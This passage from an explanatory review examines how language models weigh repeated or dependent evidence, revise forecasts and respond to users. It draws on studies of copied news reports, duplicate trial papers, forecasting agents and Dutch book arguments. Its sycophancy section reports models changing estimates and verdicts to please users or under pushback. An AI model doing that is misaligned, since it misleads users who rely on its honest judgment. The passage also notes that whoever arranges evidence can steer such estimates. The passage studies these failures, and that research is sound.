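News readers usually have to work out for themselves which articles share a source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies published by different outlets, and found them for at least 18.9% of the articles. In a labelled sample, most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndicated content.

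Metales and colleagues then tested whether four models treated copies as confirmation. They wrote false claims about 80 invented people or facts about them, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each model saw reports from invented outlets and had to answer "True" or "False" in at most 64 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cannot switch reasoning off, had a budget of 128 reasoning tokens. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted.

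| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three wordings | Three copies and note | Ten copies and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% | 51% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Llama and Phi-4 accepted a report far more often when it appeared three times than when it appeared once. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Gemini Flash already accepted nearly every report that appeared only once.

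Counting changed answers can exaggerate a small shift in the estimate, as it can with reordered evidence. For the 25% claim, treating one copy as a second report moves the estimate from 38.2% to 53.5%, which changes the answer from "False" to "True".

Without the note, some increase could also be reasonable, because the prompt did not establish that the reports were copies, and a reader might think that three editors had each checked the story. The note removes that justification, yet it made no significant difference to Llama or Phi-4. Both still accepted most of the false claims when the prompt stated that the three reports were one source, which is clear double counting.

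Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. If three copies provide only as much evidence as one report, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, the same share as after one report. With the note, it accepted none and also rejected true claims about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning and didn't count sources. When they allowed the answer "Unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it for every claim with the note, so its rejections partly reflect the forced choice.

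Acceptance also depended on the number of outlets. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the false claims and Phi-4 accepted 62%. Falsely labelling the copies as independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. A table that gave the same wire-story number for every report, without instructions for using it, reduced acceptance to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% for Flash, but Phi-4 still accepted 88%.

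Ten copies persuaded Llama and Phi-4 less often than three did. Some of Phi-4's drop came from counting answers as rejections when they hit the token limit before reaching a verdict. Excluding those answers raises its persuasion rate for ten copies from 50% to 61%, still well below 90%.

### Two papers from one clinical trial

Researchers often publish several papers about one clinical trial, such as a main report and a later analysis of side effects. The later paper can contain new information, but it isn't a second trial. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this distinction.

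One case concerned the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. In both tasks, the model saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE. In one task, it also saw a later STRIVE paper and a report of a separate trial, ARISE, and had to choose which of these two came from an independent study. In the other, run in a new conversation, it saw one added paper, assessed the evidence, and marked whether that paper was independent corroboration.

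GPT-5.5, with medium reasoning effort, chose the independent trial in all ten attempts for each of three drug claims. But in the other task, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each claim. Qwen3 4B made the same mistake for the two claims on which it gave usable answers.

GPT-5.5 recognised literal repetition. In 45 control attempts, which either repeated a passage exactly or added nothing, it never treated the evidence as new. It had difficulty with papers that had different titles and text but reported on the same patients.

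The first task may have been easier because it asked directly which study was independent. GPT-5.5 also stopped making the mistake in a kidney-disease case when the prompt stated how the papers were related or gave a general rule about papers from the same study. GPT-5.5 had the relevant information but needed a cue to use it, like the models that had the base rate in the Jason problem but ignored it.

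For two later claims, Krishna and colleagues added trial identifiers and told the models to group papers by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five attempts to none on both claims, and it still gave credit to the independent trials. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B continued to make the error every time.

These results cover only a few claims, and repeating a prompt five times does not add more. They are also based on a yes-or-no mark, so they do not show how far GPT-5.5 would have moved a probability. A longer follow-up of the same patients could justify a small increase in probability, but it was an error to count it as another study.

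### Why some repeats have little effect

Kawada and Kellis found more discounting in their arithmetic experiment, which shows a model an answer proposed by an outside source. They gave nine open models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families a second message and measured how token probabilities changed. The models largely discounted an exact repeat of a tool's message but responded to a different second message.

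The comparison with a different message is essential because an estimator that discounts its earlier evidence at each step moves less after a second report that agrees with the first, even if the two are independent. Kawada and Kellis also found that, for each unit of log-odds by which the first message had moved a model, a different second message added 0.39 to 0.71 less than it would have added alone. The models discounted exact repeats by more than this.

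The results for arithmetic, news and clinical trials are compatible because the tasks differed in how obvious they made the shared source. Repetition is most obvious when a tool sends the same message twice, since both the text and the sender are the same. In the news experiment the text was the same but the outlets differed, and in the clinical trials the text differed too. In a single study, GPT-5.5 ignored exact repeats but miscounted papers from the same trial, so the difference appears even within one model.

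Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted three differently worded reports more often than three identical ones. Models may treat identical wording as a sign of a shared source. But Llama 3.2 3B accepted identical reports about twice as often as reworded ones.

In the problems with stated dependence, the prompt stated that reports shared a source and how much this mattered, so Opus and Sol only had to do the calculation. Their near-perfect scores show that they could do it, but not that either model would discount repeated copies of a wire story it found in five newspapers.

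Other information in the prompt can also determine whether a shared source affects the answer. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the evidence was independent. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better track record, and its choices reversed completely when the sources' records were swapped. Independence may therefore have had little effect on its choices only because the track records already determined them. Asking the model for a probability would have shown whether independence still affected its confidence.

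### What the reports alone cannot reveal

Bara's paper proves that reports alone cannot always distinguish one source from several, so sometimes no amount of skill would be enough to tell them apart. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant pretends to be many.

Suppose a claim has a prior of 50%, and two reports support it. Each is right with probability p. If the second is a copy of the first, the posterior is p. If the two are independent, it is

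p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For reports that are right 65% of the time, the posteriors are 65% and 77.5%. A rule that sees only the reports and their reliability receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, q. That answer cannot equal both posteriors. Its larger error is smallest when q lies halfway between them, which gives Bara's bound:

larger error ≥ p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²])

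Any rule must be wrong in one of the two cases by at least 6.3 percentage points at 65% reliability and 7.2 points at 70%.

The theorem does not prevent a model from being coherent. Suppose it knows that half of all such pairs are copies. Copies always agree, while independent reports agree 54.5% of the time, so agreement raises the chance that the second report is a copy from 50% to 64.7%. The coherent estimate for the claim is then

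0.647 × 65% + 0.353 × 77.5% = 69.4%

This estimate is calibrated across many pairs, but it is too high for every pair of copies and too low for every independent pair. Tests that don't state how the reports are related therefore have no single correct answer.

Bara also measured the effect of ignoring shared sources. A small Claude Haiku model read memos about 300 fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue from figures in the text. A formula then combined the estimates as if they were independent and produced a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94.0% of the time with one estimate per company, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. A formula that allowed for the shared memo stayed between 85.0% and 94.0%. When 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, both formulas reached 92.7%, so the number of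 estimates did not cause the drop.

The ranges shrank too much because m reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth only

m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent reports in Bara's model. The Haiku model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its reading errors. Together with errors in the memo itself, this implies a ρ of about 0.81. By the formula, 32 readings of one memo are worth about 1.2 readings of separate memos. Asking the same model to read a document repeatedly therefore provides little new evidence.

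These formulas did the combining, so the experiment doesn't show how a language model would have weighed the 32 estimates.

Similar wording is an unreliable clue that reports share a source. Bara tested a program that grouped similar reports and treated each group as one source. Changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04.

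Metales and colleagues had a similar problem with a program that compared short runs of words. It detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that Phi-4 had rewritten. They then counted the names, numbers and quotations that did not appear in the earlier article. This detected 91% of Phi-4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent pairs. But it detected just 17% of real articles that shared a source, because journalists who rework a wire story usually add their own details.

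Besides training models on the history of each source, developers can remove copied reports before the model sees them, which can help even when detection is imperfect. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulated news stream where each false claim had one original report and ten copies. They showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of false claims accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, while the share of true claims accepted fell by no more than 4.2 points on average.

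Simply requiring two apparently separate sources worked much worse. If the program detects each copy 92% of the time, there is a 57% chance that it misses at least one of ten copies, and a single missed copy looks like a second source. Someone spreading a false story could defeat the requirement by publishing more copies.

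## Revising forecasts of real events as news arrives

Studies of real forecasts compare a model's estimates with what eventually happened or with human forecasters' estimates, because there is no exact posterior to compare them with. Nobody states the likelihoods, and the news articles overlap to an unknown degree. In studies of copied reports, by contrast, researchers can invent the claims and decide in advance which are true.

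### Outcomes and crowds as references

The outcome of one event is weak evidence of whether a forecaster updated correctly. Suppose a news item justifies a move from 60% to 65%. A forecaster who makes the move will beat one who stays at 60% by an average of only 0.0025 in Brier score. That advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,500 independent questions of this kind.

A crowd forecast provides a reference for every date, but it can lag behind the news. Suppose a site averages the forecasts of 100 people who all say 40%, and then news arrives that justifies 70%. If 30 of them revise their forecasts on the first day, the average rises only to 49%. A model that went straight to 70% would appear to over-update by 21 points. Human forecasters can also over-update, as Augenblick and Rabin found among people forecasting geopolitical events.

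### EvolveCast

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used the Metaculus crowd as their reference. Their test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news item. They treated each new comment under a question as a sign that news might have arrived, searched for articles from the week before the comment, and kept the one closest to it in meaning.

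Each model estimated the probability as of the question's date and, in a separate prompt that included the news item, as of the article's date. Yuan and colleagues then compared the change in each model's estimate with the change in the crowd's forecast.

The six models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and the others were their ordinary counterparts. The table shows how often each model's shift matched the direction of the crowd's (up, down or no change), using stated and token probabilities. The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between the model's shift and the crowd's, using stated probabilities.

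| Model | Direction matched, stated | Direction matched, token | Error in shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 1.5B | 25% | 25% | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 24% | 23% | 16.2 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 35% | 34% | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 25% | 16.0 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 34% | 33% | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 21% | 16.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often moved their forecasts in the right direction, but too little. The table doesn't support the claim about direction, since random guessing among three directions would be right a third of the time. The models did better when the prompt asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. R1 Qwen 7B then matched the crowd 47% of the time and R1 Llama 8B 49%. Both strongly favoured "no change", which is the clearest sign of conservatism in the study.

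The errors in the last column cannot show that the models updated their forecasts too little. If the crowd's forecast rises by ten points, a model whose forecast does not change and a model whose forecast rises by twenty both miss the crowd's shift by ten. The paper does not report the average size of the models' shifts or the crowd's.

Another problem is that models stated their probabilities as whole numbers from 1 to 10, so a move from 60% to 65% either disappeared or became a full step. But the scoring counted even a tiny change in the crowd's forecast as movement, so a model whose estimate shifted slightly the right way could be marked as having missed the direction.

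Yuan and colleagues also transformed the crowd's probability P before comparing it with the model's:

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−log₂(2P)))

On this scale, certainty becomes 73%, and a rise in the crowd's forecast from 60% to 90% becomes a rise from 56.5% to 70.0%. The models' answers did not go through the same formula, so a model that matched the crowd's 30-point rise would be recorded as moving more than twice as far as the crowd.

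The most serious problem is that the crowd's forecast reflected everything that had happened since the question's date, while the model saw one news item, so a coherent model should often move less than the crowd did. Matching by text similarity makes this worse, because the chosen article may not be the one that moved the crowd, and some comments contain an argument but no news.

The two larger R1 models matched the crowd's direction about three percentage points less often when they were given all the news items collected since the question's date, although the extra news should have narrowed this gap. They also did slightly worse when the prompt included the crowd's own forecast, which they could have copied. So these small models had trouble using relevant information they were given, but the study doesn't establish how far their updates fell short. It also provides no evidence about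 the much larger models that people now use for forecasting.

### Three months of news, one day at a time

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models over a longer period. It replayed the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026 one day at a time, with 330 open questions, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister. On each simulated day, an agent (a model that can search and act over many steps) could search the articles published so far and revise any of its forecasts. It could give up to five answers to each question, with a probability for each.

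They scored the forecasts in two ways. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the answer the agent rated most probable was right. The skill score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, so it is 1 for a confident correct answer, 0 for no forecast and −1 for a confident wrong one.

GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best, with an accuracy of 24.8%. When Goel and colleagues instead asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer became known, its accuracy was 31.2%. They interpret the gap as a failure to update efficiently, but the fresh start also let the agent concentrate on one question instead of managing 330. The skill score did not improve, so the agent found more right answers without assigning better probabilities overall.

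In another experiment, every agent started from the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on them by similar amounts, but no agent reached a skill score of zero by the end, even though they were told that their scores were negative. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents were anchored to the bad forecasts. The prompt could explain some of this more simply. It instructed agents not to "re-predict questions from scratch" without specific new evidence, and to skip questions that had none, so an agent that followed it would keep a bad forecast until such evidence appeared.

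Goel and colleagues also cut off new articles on the first day. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell to 17.9%, and repeated revisions made it increasingly confident until its skill score was negative. This resembles the entrenchment that He and colleagues measured when models reasoned about forecasting questions without new information. The comparison is inexact because the archive already held about 7.1 million articles, and an old article is new evidence to an agent that hasn't read it. Still, reading more old articles should not make a coherent forecaster systematically overconfident.

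The evidence on how quickly the agents reacted is more anecdotal. On the question about Nepal, GPT-5.5's forecast moved in the same direction as Polymarket's odds but slightly later. Its archive lacked social media posts, so it may have received the news later rather than reacted slowly. On some other questions, including the winner of the Super Bowl, its forecast moved before the market did.

An agent can also be slow to update because it never returns to a question. In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on the first day and then advanced the calendar without revising them, until Goel and colleagues added instructions to keep updating. In the main test, GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro revised almost every forecast.

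Slow reaction and over-updating can therefore occur together. Suppose an agent leaves a forecast at 60% for three weeks while the evidence gradually comes to justify 80%, then reads one article and jumps to 95%. The forecast was too low and is now too high. The models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* overreacted to laboratory results, but they received a new batch every round, so they could not go weeks without seeing new evidence. That study compared movement with the reduction in uncertainty. Goel and colleagues did not, but the same comparison would help show which error dominates in news forecasting.

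### Carrying a written summary forward

Kevin Murphy's forecasting agent, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (April 2026), keeps a written "belief state" to track what it has learned. After each search, the model writes down a probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions. It then picks the next search, for up to ten steps. No formula constrains the new probability, so the process resembles a Bayesian update only in form.

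Murphy ran the agent with and without the belief state on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. The results use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Model | Index without belief state | Change with belief state | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
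| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

The belief state clearly helped both Gemini models, mainly on questions from prediction markets. It did not help GPT-5.4, and it is unclear whether it did any harm because the interval for the effect just includes zero. The summary may have helped the Gemini models by steadying their estimates. The typical spread between repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same market question fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The summary may also have led to better searches, and Murphy could not separate the two explanations.

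If the summary captured everything relevant, the agent could discard the older search results without loss. Murphy tried discarding them with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 further questions. The index rose by 2.4 points, but the interval ran from −0.17 to 4.36, so the experiment does not settle whether the older text helps or hurts.

Other forecasting agents keep similar records. In *AlphaBet* (2026), the prompt instructs the agent to keep a dated ledger of evidence and to move its probabilities "only as far as that evidence justifies". *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses the same kind of notebook. In its example, the agent marks an early rumour of a regulator's approval as superseded once the regulator opens a formal review. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), the agent returns to the same question on several dates and compares its notes to learn what it overlooked,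 without waiting for the outcome. The comparison can correct an omission that later news exposes, but not an error repeated in all the notes.

### Adding up the evidence by formula

Murphy also tested a more literal version of Bayes' rule. In this version, the model only judges the evidence, and a formula combines the judgements:

logit(final estimate) = logit(prior) + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Each λ stands in for the log-likelihood ratio of one set of search results. To get it, Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, on a scale from 0 to 10, and gave a separate rating for the case where it was not. If the ratings are r₁ and r₀, then

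λ = log[(r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)]

The 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing infinite evidence. Asking the model directly for the log-likelihood ratio worked worse because its answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

The discount α allows for overlap between search results. Suppose a claim starts at 25% and three articles each get ratings of 8 and 3, which gives each article a likelihood ratio of 2.43. With α = 1, the estimate rises to 82.7%, which is right if the articles are independent. With α = 0.35, it rises only to 45.8%, close to the 44.7% that would be right if two of the articles were copies of the third. A single discount cannot be right in both cases, and an instruction to count each source once has the same problem.

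Murphy gave both methods the same recorded search results for 80 questions. The table includes the best version of the formula that used the full text of the results and the best version that used short summaries.

| Method | Best α | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the probability itself | – | 70.4 | 0.088 |
| Formula, summarised results | 0.35 | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| Formula, full text | 0.35 | 64.9 | 0.123 |
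| Prior only | 0 | 63.1 | 0.136 |

The formula recovered only about a third of the improvement that the model achieved by writing its own probability. Murphy chose each α on the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the formula. In one version, where the ratings took account of the full text of all earlier results, the best α was zero, meaning the formula was most accurate when it ignored the ratings.

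Some differences between versions of the formula are too small to interpret. At α = 0.35, removing the belief summary from the version that used summarised results raised the Brier score by 0.0057 (95% interval −0.0122 to 0.0290), so the summary could have helped, hurt or made no difference. The gap between the formula and the model's own estimate is larger, but it too is based on point estimates from a small set of questions.

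This result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that heuristic updates often beat exact calculations from a model's own likelihoods. A typicality rating is a rough substitute for a likelihood, and it can easily fail to reflect how much an article repeats what the agent has already read.

### Where AI forecasters stand

In late 2026, the best AI forecasters are close to the best human ones in accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. But four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

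In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation.

Prediction markets were still more accurate than the language-model agents tested in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026). On 126 Polymarket questions that closed around the start of September 2026, the market's Brier score was 0.134. The best agent, built on a 35-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting, scored 0.147, and an agent based on GPT-5.5 scored 0.205.

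Many forecasting systems also see the market price, which makes it harder to tell how well they update on their own, because an agent that copied every price would match the market's updates without evaluating any news. In Murphy's tests, repeating the market price gave a Brier Index of 81.5 on market questions. His agent, which saw the price too, scored 83.8, and the difference was not statistically significant.

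Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity, arguing that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. Moving with a market can be coherent, because prices are evidence and an AI could learn to discount sudden swings. But if a forecast closely follows the price, its accuracy mostly reflects how well the market updates.

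### Good forecasts from erratic updates

Metaculus ranked the bots in its spring 2026 tournament by a spot score, which counts only the forecast that stands at one moment. The score doesn't depend on how a bot reached that forecast, so a bot can do well without ever revising an estimate.

In one of Murphy's examples, an agent's estimate changed widely before reaching a reasonable value. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five runs, the estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after the agent read that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after the agent found that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. The estimate stayed there for seven more steps, then dropped to 28% when the agent submitted its forecast. Murphy attributes the last drop to the agent combining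 earlier concerns about the site's static map images, not to a new search result.

The site did not make the change in time, so 28% was a much better forecast than the five-run average of 57%. But the squared changes in the agent's estimate, including the final step from 28% to the outcome, add up to 0.78, about three times the initial uncertainty of 0.25. Under Bayes' rule, the two should be equal on average. A single sequence of forecasts cannot prove incoherence, since a coherent forecaster could move this much in up to 32% of cases. Still, someone who consulted the agent a few steps earlier would have received a very different answer based on much the same evidence.

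Chai and colleagues checked 150 runs on 30 live Polymarket questions by hand for reasoning errors, including overstated evidence and changes in probability without enough support. Runs with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes cannot reveal errors in the process, but 30 events are too few to support such a general claim. They also counted only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, so an unjustified jump from 60% to 90% would not have affected the result.

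In a separate analysis, the agents' Brier scores generally improved from the first belief state to the last. This shows that the agents learned something from their searches, but a forecaster who consistently moved half as far as the evidence justified would also improve. The total-probability check can expose some of this under-updating before the outcome is known.

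## What incoherent updating costs people who take a model's advice

Even when a model's final estimate is good, it doesn't help someone who has already acted on a bad earlier one. Other people may also be able to exploit the errors in those earlier estimates.

### Bets against a predictable adviser

Suppose an adviser gives a claim a 50% probability today and will predictably say 60% tomorrow, whatever it learns in between. If the adviser trades at its own estimates, a trader who knows this can buy a bet from it today for 50 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, and sell the bet back tomorrow for 60 cents. The trader makes 10 cents whether or not the claim is true.

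The philosopher David Lewis devised a general version of this argument, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973. It applies to anyone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the bets in full. In the diabetes example, the adviser's prior is 30%, the chance of a high glucose reading is 28.5%, and the adviser's own likelihoods imply a posterior of 63.2% after such a reading. Suppose the adviser is conservative and will say only 45%. Before the test, a bookmaker sells it three bets at prices it considers fair. If the reading is high, the bookmaker buys a fourth bet from the adviser at a price set by the adviser's new estimate.

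| Bet | Adviser pays | High reading, diabetes | High reading, no diabetes | Lower reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 if the reading is high and the patient has diabetes | $180.00 | +$1,000.00 | $0 | $0 |
| $631.58 if the reading is not high | $451.58 | $0 | $0 | +$631.58 |
| $181.58 if the reading is high | $51.75 | +$181.58 | +$181.58 | $0 |
| After a high reading, adviser sells a $1,000 bet on diabetes for $450 | – | −$550.00 | +$450.00 | – |
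| Result after paying $683.33 | | −$51.75 | −$51.75 | −$51.75 |

The loss equals the gap between 63.2% and 45%, times the chance of a high reading, times the $1,000 stake. If the adviser over-updates, the bookmaker reverses the bets. Philosophers call this set of bets a diachronic Dutch book, because the last bet must be placed after the others. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives a smaller example in which the bettor loses two cents whatever happens. Brian Skyrms showed that someone who follows Bayes' rule avoids this kind of guaranteed loss.

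Bas van Fraassen noticed that the bookmaker has to know in advance that the adviser will say 45%. The bookmaker can't guarantee a profit against someone who has no fixed rule and comes up with a number on the day. A language model is easier to exploit this way than a person, because anyone with access to the same model can show it both possible readings beforehand and see how it answers.

Advisers don't bet, and even a bettor with incoherent estimates can refuse the bets. She would make a guaranteed gain if the bookmaker took the other side by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore takes the bets to show a tension in the adviser's plans, whether or not anyone loses money.

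A user who trades on the advice also loses less than the adviser would by trading at its own estimates, because the user trades at market prices. Suppose the market price stays at 55 cents while the adviser's estimate drifts from 60% to 50% for no reason. The user buys and sells at 55 cents and loses only the trading fees. The guaranteed loss applies to a system that offers to trade at its own estimates, which few advisers do.

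Some philosophers distrust the betting argument because a similar set of bets supports a principle called Reflection. Under this principle, if you learned that you would later give a claim a probability of 60%, you should give it 60% now. Talbott's counterexample is a person who is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She expects to forget by next year and then put the chance at 10%, because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten. She can predict that her estimate will fall, but it would be silly to lower it now. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* asks whether such cases discredit all betting arguments over time, and the philosopher Gallow argues that the betting arguments for Bayesian updating are invalid.

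Like the spaghetti eater, a language model can lose early evidence if a long conversation pushes it out of the text the model can read. If the model's estimate then changes in a predictable way, the user will get inconsistent advice, but the earlier estimate may be the better one.

### Control over the evidence

Order effects and double counting let whoever arranges the evidence influence the estimate. In the earlier example, three supporting reports and two contrary ones should have given 65%, but a forgetful estimator ended anywhere from 46.3% to 71.9%, depending on the order of the reports. If a buyer takes advice from such an estimator, a seller who compiles the reports can shift the estimate within that range by choosing their order.

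Repetition can do more damage, and copies are easier to produce than new evidence. If an adviser gives a claim a 25% probability, then sees a report that is right 65% of the time and six copies of it, counting every copy in full raises the probability to 96.2%. Counting the report once gives the correct figure, 38.2%.

Coherent updating protects against both tricks, but not against a seller who withholds reports. If the seller passes on only the three supporting reports and the adviser treats them as the complete set, applying Bayes' rule correctly gives 86.5%. No ordering of all five reports could push the forgetful adviser that far from 65%. A coherent adviser can correct for the missing reports only if it allows for the possibility that someone selected the evidence.

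### A treatment threshold crossed too early

Many decisions depend on an intermediate estimate, because someone has to choose whether to act now or gather more evidence. Suppose a treatment gives patients with a disease 3 units of benefit and does 7 units of harm to patients without it. If p is the probability of disease, treating is better when 3p > 7(1 − p), or when p is above 70%. The prior is 30%, and two independent tests are each right 80% of the time, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 4 and a negative result divides them by 4. The table compares Bayes' rule with an adviser that gives the evidence 1.5 times its proper weight and one that gives it half.

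| Results so far | Bayes' rule | Over-updating | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| One positive | 63.2% | 77.4% | 46.2% |
| One positive, one negative | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Two positives | 87.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% |

The over-updating adviser's estimate crosses the threshold after one positive result. Of every 190 patients with that result, 120 have the disease and 70 do not, so treating them all produces 360 units of benefit and 490 of harm. If the doctor treats only those whose second test is also positive, 96 patients with the disease and 14 without it get the treatment, which produces 288 units of benefit and 98 of harm. Treating after one result therefore leads to a net loss of 130 units instead of a net gain of 190, leaving aside the cost of the second test.

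When the second test is negative, the over-updating adviser's estimate returns to exactly 30%. An evaluation that scored only final estimates would score those cases as correct, even though the patients had already received a harmful treatment. The conservative adviser makes the opposite mistake and never recommends treatment, even after two positive results.

An error in a probability estimate doesn't change the decision unless it moves the estimate across the decision threshold. If the treatment were worthwhile above 50%, the over-updating adviser and the Bayesian one would both recommend it after one positive result. But a bad intermediate estimate can also lead to a poor choice of the next test, which may have contributed to the lost accuracy in ProteinWorld.

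### How much a user's opinion moves a model

Users supply much of the evidence and often an opinion. A coherent adviser should give that opinion some weight, because people are often right. If the user is right with probability r whether or not the claim is true, the opinion should shift the log-odds by log[r/(1 − r)] toward the user's view. Sycophancy is the part of the model's shift that comes from pleasing the user.

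To separate the two, Atwell and colleagues asked each model for the probability of an outcome in three versions of a prompt. One contained no opinion, one included a named person's belief that the outcome would occur, and one attributed that belief to the user. The questions concerned how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds when the models stated a percentage directly. The last column shows the reliability that would justify the whole shift.

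| Model | User's opinion compared with none | User's opinion compared with a named person's | Implied reliability of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | 1.163 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | 0.624 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.351 | 65% |
| Phi-4 | 0.294 | 0.201 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.075 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.069 | 54% |

None of the implied reliabilities is absurd. The difference between the models' responses to the user and to the named person is better evidence of sycophancy, since the prompts gave no reason to think the user knew more. Llama 3.2 1B's estimates shifted as if the user were a fairly good source, but did not shift when the same opinion came from anyone else. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion came from someone else.

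Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. Adding the user's opinion changed the typical error by between −3.2 and +5.9 percentage points. They report that the error rose when a model had already over-updated and usually fell when it had under-updated. The error had to rise in the over-updated cases, because they counted only cases in which the opinion raised the estimate, and those estimates were already too high.

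The implied posterior also covers only the original evidence, so this measure counts even a justified response to the user's opinion as an error. A complete test would ask the model how likely the user would be to hold the opinion if it were true and if it were false. The experiment shows that users' opinions have extra influence, but it doesn't establish how much they should have.

Newer models differ widely in how they respond to pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often eleven models, nine of them run without visible reasoning, changed their verdicts on 240 short moral stories after a user pushed back, compared with a control without pushback. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering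 another, the increase was only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13.1 points after an opposite opinion and 21.7 after mild questioning. Claude Opus 5 showed no increase in either case. Across the models, the effect of stating an opinion was almost unrelated to the effect of questioning the verdict.

The effects were nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's answers were already divided. A coherent model would also show some of this pattern, because a small shift can reverse a verdict near 50%. Changed answers are sometimes improvements. On arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

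### Taking part in a conversation

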